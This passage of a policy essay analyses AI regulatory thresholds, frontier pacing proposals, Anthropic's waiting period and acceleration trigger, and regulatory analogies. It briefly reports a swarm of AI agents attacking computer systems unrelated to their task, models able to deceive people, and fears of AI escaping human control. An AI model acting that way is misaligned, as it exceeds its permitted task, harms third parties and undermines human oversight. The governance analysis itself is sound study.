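That stability follows largely from the assumptions. Suppose the largest model uses 20% of a year's training compute, and the average model within a factor of ten of it uses 30% as much as the largest. Each of these models then uses 6% of the total on average, so if together they use 90%, there are 15 of them. If total compute quadruples and the shares stay the same, each model uses four times as much compute and there are still 15. The number would change if compute became more or less concentrated in a few companies, which is one reason the intervals are so wide.

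Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and all the observed numbers fell within the 90% intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because they built the model using data from the same years. In 2021, 19 models were within a factor of ten of the largest, about twice the median estimate of 9.

Later counts are a better test of the forecasts, but only for the first year. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models with at least 10²⁵ operations and mentions another 22 that might qualify, so the forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of 2025 looks reasonable. The forecast for 10²⁶ is harder to check because eight models on the list have no numerical estimate. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above that threshold.

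Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. The two forecasts are fairly close, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they could share the same errors. The database leaves out many less prominent models, especially those far below the frontier. The number of models the EU regulates will also differ from the forecasts, because the Act doesn't apply to models available only outside the EU and may apply to modified versions that the forecasts don't count.

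Both fixed and relative thresholds are harder to apply when developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI then estimates a model's compute from its test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator relying on them could easily put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. A relative threshold also depends on knowing the largest training run. The largest known one is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, so a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10²⁵. Only 6 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on the mid-2025 list reach that level. If another company had secretly used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, the threshold should be ten times higher. A relative threshold therefore needs compulsory reporting of the largest runs.

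### When a capability slips below a fixed line

A fixed compute line doesn't keep covering the same capabilities, because training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the amount needed after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

C₀ is the amount needed at the start. The capability falls below a line L after log(C₀/L) / log(g) years.

Estimates of g vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts progress in algorithmic efficiency at about 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this is close to two other estimates, including one from Epoch AI in which the compute needed halves every eight months. Epoch AI's more recent essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the reduction in compute at several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

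The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the least compute used to reach that level fell. The figure of 60 depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and the median across levels is about 16.

The table applies these rates to a capability that first takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimate for Grok 4.

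| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after one year | Time until it falls below 10²⁶ | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 18 months | 3.6 years |
| 10 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 16 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 7 months | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 11 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match the original model after a year and a half without becoming subject to SB 53. The EU's threshold would cover such a model for longer, and the Commission could still designate the model once it fell below the threshold.

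I think the higher estimates are more relevant to known dangers, though less certain. A rule meant to keep track of a dangerous capability has to account for the cheapest way to reproduce it, and MIRI's method comes closest to measuring that. Some of the gain may come from training small models on larger models' answers, which would help people copy an existing level of capability but not reach a new one.

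*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments must lower a compute threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10²⁶ threshold is supposed to rise, so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. The two recommendations serve different purposes and lead to very different thresholds within a few years. Training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ and followed the frontier would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold that followed a fixed capability would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ over the same period, 225 times lower.

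### An export rule that followed open-weight models

The United States briefly combined a fixed threshold with a relative exemption. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited exports of advanced chips and model weights. The controls on weights applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

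The reasoning was that a foreign buyer gains little from a closed model if a better one is free to download. But the exemption would have grown with every improvement in open-weight models, without any decision by the government. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, as AISI found for cyber capabilities in mid-2026, the control would have covered a leading closed model for only about half a year. A foreign developer could also have ended the control by publishing a stronger open-weight model.

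The exemption used a more reliable comparison than the computer export limits of the 1990s did, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model, while officials often had to guess how good foreign computers were. But it still needed a definition of "less powerful", because a closed model that is worse overall may be better at designing pathogens. A safer exemption would require the open-weight model to be at least as capable as the closed one in each dangerous field.

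In May 2025, just before most of the framework's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the framework. The exemption for weaker closed models was therefore never really tested.

### Matching the test to its purpose

A relative test suits a rule meant to discover new dangers, because the most capable models are the most likely to do something no earlier model could. A small regulator can also examine 15 models much more thoroughly than 165. Finally, a relative test spares companies behind the frontier from the rule's requirements, which is one of SB 53's stated aims.

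A relative test works badly for known dangers. Suppose testers find in 2026 that one model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. By 2028, 40 models can do the same, but only 10 of them are among the 15 models nearest the frontier. A test that covers only those 15 would exempt the other 30 just as the capability became common. The exempt models would still need safeguards, even though testers would no longer need to discover what they can do.

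Applying the full set of duties to all of them would be expensive. Kumar and Manning suggest either making the duties more proportionate for less risky models while increasing governments' capacity, or excluding some models. The first option is better for known dangers, because checking for a danger testers already understand should cost much less than searching for new ones. Suppose a full investigation costs $2 million and a standard test for known dangers costs $50,000. Fully investigating all 165 models that may be above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 would cost $330 million. Fully investigating 15 and giving the other 150 the standard test would cost $37.5 million.

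A rule could therefore use a relative test to decide which models need a full investigation, and a fixed capability test to decide which need safeguards. Hobbhahn and colleagues' method could supply part of the fixed test if the regulator kept the same reference model. The fixed test would also need to cover each specific danger, since general scores can miss them. A model would keep needing safeguards until new evidence showed that its capabilities were no longer dangerous, even if many other models had overtaken it.

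Compute could still serve as an early warning in such a rule, but the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, and the rule would then cover many more developers. *The Closing Window* warns that the threshold can't keep falling forever, because governments can't monitor every small cluster of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, no threshold based on compute would work.

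## Limiting how fast the frontier moves

A frontier-indexed standard changes only as fast as the frontier does, so governments or companies could also control it by slowing the frontier down. People call this "pacing", and they use the word for at least three kinds of rule:

- A level limit sets the highest capability a model may have, such as a score of 40 out of 100.
- A speed limit sets how much capability may grow in a given time, such as 1 point a month.
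- An acceleration trigger compares the current speed with an earlier one and requires some action if the ratio gets too high.

A developer whose models go from 20 to 38 in a month stays under the level limit of 40 but breaks the speed limit. A developer whose models improve by 5 points every month breaks the speed limit each time but never sets off the trigger.

### Why an indexed standard still loosens

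Suppose a ceiling follows the best available model, which scores 20 and improves by 2 points a month. After a year, the ceiling reaches 44. If a speed limit halves that rate, the ceiling reaches 32 after one year and 44 after two. It still loosens, by the sign rule, because the hazard is still rising.

The extra year helps only if outside defences keep improving during it. Suppose they neutralise 1 more point of capability each month. By the time the ceiling reaches 44, the tolerated risk has risen by 12 points without the speed limit, but not at all with it. However, if defences improve only because defenders get better models, halving the speed of capability growth could also halve how fast defences improve. The tolerated risk would then rise by the same 12 points, but take a year longer to do so.

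In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety researchers could now make good use of the time gained by slowing down. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models can, so researchers can study their failures directly. He believed an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

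Some evidence suggests that safety research also depends on capability. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. A rule that barred the use of new models in all research would therefore slow safety work too.

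### The waiting period

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

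In November, Dario Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a company could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. According to the passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and it can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. This wait could also get longer, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

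How much a wait slows progress depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. The table shows the reduction in generations per year, assuming each generation depends entirely on help from the one before and nothing useful happens during the wait.

| Time between generations without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% | 33% | 43% |
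| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models. But a fixed wait is still useful because it slows progress more as the cycle gets shorter. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26.

However, the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. A company could also avoid the wait by developing a series of models, each only slightly better than one it is already allowed to use, so none has "significantly greater" capabilities. The law could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

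Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would add up to only 84 days if six more generations remain before AI escapes human control. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. His objection is therefore strong against Anthropic's wait but much weaker against the legal one.

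Amodei also proposed capability thresholds, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises as blocking the training or deployment of a model without matching gains in safety and security. These thresholds would limit the level of capability. The limit would rise as protection improved, so a rival's release of a more dangerous model would not raise it.

### Anthropic's acceleration trigger

Anthropic's policy contains an acceleration trigger, its threshold for automated AI research. There are two ways to meet it. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, for which three things must be true:

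- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the comparison rate.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

In the policy's example, effective computing power normally grows 9-fold a year, from a 3-fold increase in computing and a 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Growth of 81-fold in a year counts as a doubling of that pace. If computing still grows 3-fold, reaching 81-fold requires a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is three years of the usual algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

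This makes the test harder to meet than it may sound. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, efficiency would improve 9-fold and effective computing power would grow 27-fold. That is only 1.5 times the normal rate, which would not meet the threshold.

A large increase in researchers' output does not necessarily speed up capability progress by the same factor. The typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, but capabilities did not improve eight times as fast.

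The July 2026 clarification excludes steady overall progress, so it can leave out a large contribution from AI. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year as easy improvements ran out, and AI tools bring it back to 9-fold. AI then accounts for half of the progress, measured in years of progress at the old rate, but the threshold isn't met. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is that such a trend might continue at the same pace.

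That makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but people can also lose track of how a company develops its models even if progress doesn't speed up. Researchers who let AI do half their work may understand much less of it. The other way to reach the threshold, which is for AI to be able to replace the whole research staff, would catch this problem only very late. A rule-writer concerned about human oversight should therefore measure how much of the research AI does, separately from how fast capabilities improve.

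### What happens if the comparison rate goes up

An acceleration trigger can drift just as a capability ceiling can. Suppose a rule compares each year's rate of progress with the previous year's and requires action only if the rate doubles. If progress speeds up by a factor of 1.9 every year, it is almost seven times as fast after three years, but the rule never requires action. If the rule instead compared each year's rate with the starting rate, it would require action in the second year.

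Anthropic's wording gives some protection against this. Anthropic compares current progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and with the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. Faster progress made with significant AI contributions therefore can't raise the observed rate used for comparison.

But Anthropic decides which periods count as free of significant AI contributions. Zinner reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI caused a speed-up in 2025, but considered AI a key factor in the faster trends continuing afterwards. If Anthropic counted the faster period as free of significant AI contributions and that period lasted for three generations, the comparison rate would rise. Raising it from 9-fold to 27-fold a year would raise the threshold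 from 81-fold to 729-fold.

The expected rate can rise too. If a company plans to buy much more computing power, it should expect faster progress even without AI's help. A rule could avoid both problems by stating the comparison rate as a number, with the dates it was measured over and the method used.

### How Anthropic met its own threshold

Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had determined it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on expected models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

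The two findings are compatible because one is about a single model and the other about the trend across models. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Allowing a company to act on expectations is sensible, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic warned in an October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added in an early November filing that this had already happened.

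A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR saw more, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

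Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated that the figures in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR later estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold falls well inside that range. The estimate also depends on how analysts draw the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted METR's graph quite well.

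Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its policy calls for:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats from staff or from other AI systems
- systematic assessments of its models' alignment
- internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than the outsiders in its reward programmes do together
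- risk reports on this work, with review by at least one outside expert.

It is unclear whether the determination also activates the competitor-related commitments that depend on a "highly capable" model. That term describes a single model, and Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but some of the commitments apply even if such a model is only imminent.

### Measuring speed with pretraining loss

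A speed limit needs a measure that stays comparable for years, but many benchmarks become useless once models solve them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is measured after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

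Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, as a step towards "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts". As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. This would create a series of limits on the level of capability. The speed at which the permitted level rose would depend on how quickly monitoring improved, and it would stop rising if monitoring stopped improving.

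OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on the same private sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

If a rule allowed the loss to fall by 0.05 a year, OpenAI would have complied easily until early 2026 and then exceeded the limit threefold. But if the rule used the average since GPT-3.5 in 2022, OpenAI would still comply, because the slow years would offset the fast months. The rule therefore has to specify the period over which to measure speed. Measuring over a short period reveals a sudden acceleration early but can make a single large improvement look like a lasting trend.

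OpenAI's acceleration may be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress could slow again even if no one limits it. The fast period lasted less than a year, so the data can't yet rule out this explanation.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A developer under a loss limit would therefore have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also look for better training methods while waiting for the limit to rise.

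The measures can also give different speeds. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend, but two indices of general capability, ECI and MCI, did not. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how much models gain from longer outputs.

Limiting training compute is no better. An Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ operations in training (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A limit on the growth of the largest training runs could miss most of that progress.

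A workable speed limit would probably need at least two measures, and the stricter one would apply. Loss could measure progress from pretraining, and tests of finished models could measure progress from reinforcement learning. An outside body would also have to hold the text used to measure loss, because a developer that knew the text could train on it. Developers would also need to be measured on the same text. OpenAI's sample comes from its own code, so the figures can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

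### The delay and the release pause

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was still unsatisfactory by then, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company also began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

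Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that the pause is to last until the filters that detect misuse improve.

A release pause protects the public from misuse but does little to slow the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and that the November model was much more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Anthropic could use such a model to develop the next one after only 14 days, even if the public never got access to the first.

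The pause also affects standards that use released models as their baseline. The ceiling stays where it is while companies hold back their best models. If the best released model scores 50 and the best internal one scores 70, the ceiling jumps 20 points the day the company releases the internal model. Anyone who uses such a baseline should plan for this, for example by limiting how far the ceiling can rise in one update.

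### Does pacing mainly benefit the leader?

A leading company that calls for a slowdown may want to protect its lead. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped after the November announcement, and Parekh put the rise at about 8% in early trading.

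The share price is weak evidence about motive, because investors may have expected the delay to prevent a costly accident. It does suggest that they didn't think a six-week delay would harm the company much.

A limit's effect on competition depends on which developers it slows. If it slows every developer equally, the leader keeps its lead and has longer to profit from it, but if it slows only the leader, competitors catch up. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would protect the leader from its closest competitors but let those further behind gain on it. Anthropic's voluntary steps give competitors an advantage, but the steps are small, and Amodei calls them experiments.

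### Rivals outside the agreement

According to Parekh, Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six legal waiting periods could add up to 12 to 18 months, enough to use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. This helps explain why Amodei wants both coordination with China and tighter export controls. Anthropic's own wait, 84 days in total, would use up much less of the lead.

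Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. This conclusion follows if a developer expects its own system to be catastrophic. Amodei doesn't expect this of Anthropic's systems, and has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely.

A less demanding reply to Amodei is that Anthropic could slow down somewhat more without losing all of its influence. He argues for staying near the front because a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, but he accepts in a footnote to his November essay that this works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026) uses this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that a company racing for the lead also induces others to race.

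The measures governments have agreed on fall well short of limiting the speed of AI development. Amodei mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated steps similar to embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and a US-China hotline for reporting incidents. Evaluators and a hotline could help governments learn what developers are doing, but neither slows development by itself. Parekh reports that the heads of several large AI companies supported the September plan within hours, but that Nvidia's chief executive opposed it and officials in Washington called it a hoax. According to Parekh, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may change the prospects for a law.

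The Council on Foreign Relations sees "extraordinary barriers" to controlling recursive self-improvement, and verification is one of the hardest. Anthropic has pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose precedent. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may see no outward sign that a company is using a model for forbidden research. Evaluators with employee-like access could check the logs of what each model worked on. They would still have to judge whether a project that makes a model both more reliable and more capable counts as safety work, which is allowed during the waiting period, or as capability research, which is not.

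## Making a standard able to tighten

Slowing the frontier makes a hazard-indexed limit move less, but making the limit stricter requires changing the rule itself. Some of the available changes only stop a limit from loosening, while others can lower it.

### Stopping a limit from loosening

The simplest device is a frozen baseline, which keeps F at its value on a stated date. It has the problems described earlier, such as the difficulty of measuring an old baseline, and it can also fail if someone removes the date. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework defined one threshold as speeding up AI research to, for example, twice its "2020–2024 rates". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the September version mentions only "historical rates".

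Anthropic's threshold for AI research also no longer gives dates for the rate of progress it uses as a comparison. The 2024 version, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), used the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated this as a 35-fold increase in effective computing power a year, so two years of progress in one year meant a roughly 1,000-fold increase. Removing the dates left Anthropic more to decide, though it did not necessarily loosen the threshold.

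An absolute ceiling, C, can sit above a relative test, so that whichever limit is lower applies:

T(t) = min(F(t) + m, C)

In the earlier chain of releases, which started at 20 and rose by 3 points each time, a ceiling of 35 would allow five releases and then prevent any further rise. Until then, the relative test would still block sudden jumps.

The drawback of a ceiling is that someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and regulators disagree widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. AI companies have mostly avoided the decision. Sixteen companies committed in May 2024 to setting thresholds for intolerable risks, according to Raman and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues later assessed twelve companies' frameworks and scored every one below 25%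 on defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify.

A risk limit fails if the risk estimates are wrong or biased, and a company that has to stay below the limit has a reason to estimate low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests asking separate assessors to estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. Until risk estimates are more reliable, it recommends using risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which testers can check more easily.

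A one-way rule lets a limit move only in the stricter direction:

T(t) = min(T(t − 1), F(t) + m)

A limit can be set to the lower of its previous value and the value the current baseline gives. While capabilities rise, this has the same effect as freezing the baseline. If the baseline falls, the limit falls with it and stays there. A minimum level of safeguards is set to the higher of the two values instead, so every improvement in the baseline becomes permanent.

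US law on appliance efficiency lets regulators tighten a standard but not loosen it. In January 2001, the Department of Energy required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. Under a new administration, it reduced the improvement to 20%, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the law did not allow this. Such a rule makes mistakes hard to correct, which may make officials reluctant to set a strict limit. The legislature that passed the rule can also still change it.

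### Making a limit stricter

A total risk budget limits all developers together. If developer i adds risk rᵢ and the budget is B, the rule is:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ B

Suppose the budget allows a 1 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and five developers have 0.2 points each. A sixth can enter only if the others give up part of their shares or the regulator has kept some of the budget in reserve. The regulator can tighten the rule by shrinking the budget, and developers have a reason to report a competitor that exceeds its share.

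The hardest part is dividing the budget. Equal shares give a company with ten users as much as one with a billion, while shares based on current risk reward the least careful companies. The budget also fails if developers report only their marginal risk. In the earlier example with three developers, their marginal risks would have added up to less than a tenth of the total. A budget therefore has to count the risk from each model on its own, then adjust for overlap where several models enable the same attack.

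A schedule can shrink the margin without a new decision each year. The US set fixed limits on lead in leaded petrol, which fell from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. A shrinking margin can't offset a rising baseline for long, so an AI schedule should use a frozen baseline or a minimum level of safeguards. It might require models to withstand an expert attacker for 10 hours in 2027, 20 in 2028 and 40 in 2029.

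To set a schedule for tightening, the regulator has to guess what companies will be able to achieve. When lead was phased out of petrol, refiners already knew how to make petrol without it, but nobody knows whether safeguards can double in strength every year. If they can't, companies will ask for a delay, and if officials grant one every year, the standard never tightens. A rule can make postponement harder by requiring officials to publish their reasons and set a new date.

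The last device is compulsory review by someone outside the regulated companies. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its national air-quality limits at least every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. For nitrogen dioxide, EPA completed reviews in 1985, 1996, 2010 and 2018, well behind that timetable. Each time it kept the annual limit set in 1971, but in 2010 it added a limit on hourly peaks. Review can therefore help regulators find a gap in a standard, but it does not guarantee that they will tighten it.

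AI companies' own arrangements give outsiders less power. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Its rules for reviewing risk reports are stricter. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their disagreements and recommendations, but they can't change a threshold.

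A stronger rule would give the reviewer access to test results and the power to lower a limit. It could also lower the limit automatically if the review is late. Otherwise, a company that benefits from the current limit can gain time by withholding information. The reviewer would need enough staff to meet the deadline, because an automatic cut made without evidence would be hard to defend.

### How US air-quality law uses up an allowance

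US air-quality law combines a baseline, a permitted increase and an absolute ceiling in areas whose air already meets national limits. The programme aims to prevent "significant deterioration" in such areas. For nitrogen dioxide, it uses these annual averages, in micrograms per cubic metre:

- The baseline is the concentration in the area when the first company applies for a major permit there, counting only applications after February 1988.
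- The permitted increase, or increment, is 25 in most areas but only 2.5 in large national parks and wilderness areas.
- The national ceiling is 100.

The highest concentration the rules allow in most areas is therefore:

min(baseline + 25, 100)

Suppose the baseline in an ordinary area is 30. The table shows how a series of changes would use up the increment at the most affected location.

| Event | Change in concentration | Increment used | Increment left |
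|---|---|---|---|
| A factory opens | +9 | 9 | 16 |
| A power station opens | +8 | 17 | 8 |
| Traffic and small businesses grow | +3 | 20 | 5 |
| A boiler from before the baseline date closes | −4 | 16 | 9 |
| A second factory applies to add 11 | +11 | 27 | None |

The second factory can't get a permit as proposed. Its owner could cut the factory's contribution to 9 or arrange for another source to reduce its emissions. Pollution would still be far below the national ceiling, but the area would have used its whole increment. In an area with a baseline of 90, the ceiling would leave room for only 10.

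If the law instead let each new factory add 9 to the concentration at the time it applied, seven factories could raise the concentration from 30 to 93. Under the actual law, all new factories share one allowance. Each major new source must also use the best available control technology, so a company can't claim part of the increment just because it is available.

The increment doesn't tighten on its own. It stops a long series of permits from making clean air as polluted as the national ceiling allows. Only a lower ceiling, or a change in the increment, would make the law stricter.

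Regulators usually use computer models of how pollution spreads to calculate how much of the increment sources have used. They compare emissions before and after the baseline date, so they need good emissions records more than an old air sample. A source that adds less than 1 microgram can generally skip the full analysis of combined pollution. Its emissions still count in later analyses, but several such sources could together use a large part of the increment before anyone examines the total.

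### What an AI version would have to measure

To copy this system, an AI regulator would need several measurements:

- a common unit of risk, such as the proportion of novices who succeed in a harmful task
- a recorded baseline from a stated date, with tests that others can repeat
- an estimate, before release, of how much each new model would add
- a register of the models people can already use, including modified open-weight models
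- a way to calculate the combined effect of all those models.

Measuring the combined risk from many AI models is harder than measuring the combined nitrogen dioxide from many sources. Pollution from two factories roughly adds up, but an attacker who can choose between two similar models may do no better than with one. For misuse, the regulator could track the highest success rate an attacker could achieve with any available model. For accidents, it could add up incidents across all models, since each model's users face their own risk.

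The main obstacle is that AI may already have used up the increment. In the earlier laboratory example, the best open-weight model was 30 percentage points above the 2023 baseline, twice an increment of 15 points. When an area exceeds its air-quality increment, the state has to correct the problem, for example by making existing sources cut their emissions. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so an AI regulator would have to protect the increment before release and keep part of it in reserve.

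### Reducing risk below the limit

Companies can reasonably treat an increment as an amount they are entitled to use. British safety practice avoids this by adding a duty to keep reducing risk below the limit. In the nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

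This duty can tighten without any change to its wording. Suppose a safety system would prevent harm worth £1 million, and the regulator treats any cost above three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate. An operator doesn't have to install the system at £5 million but must do so once the price falls to £2 million. An AI developer under the same duty would have to add a better misuse filter once the filter became cheap enough, even if no competitor used it. A best-performer rule would require the filter only after another company had shown that it worked.

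The duty depends on estimates of both risk and cost. An AI company could exaggerate the cost of a safeguard or include revenue lost from a delayed release. If those costs rose, it might argue that it could remove a safeguard it already had. The upper limit protects against the worst results of such arguments, and a one-way rule could prevent the company from removing the safeguard.

For catastrophic risks, a regulator might also want the limit on an accident's probability to fall faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 people and 1 in 10 million a year for accidents that kill 100, so ten times as many deaths require a probability 100 times lower.

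### Would fixed standards be enough?

Setting fixed thresholds, an obvious remedy if moving baselines cause the trouble, is easy, but keeping them fixed is harder. Anthropic's early policies contained many thresholds that didn't depend on competitors, and the company changed several of them as its models became more capable.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 protections for models with early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. A comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the trigger as passing at least 50% of a set of tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model reaches if it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert 2 to 8 hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but does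 not automatically upgrade the model's protections.

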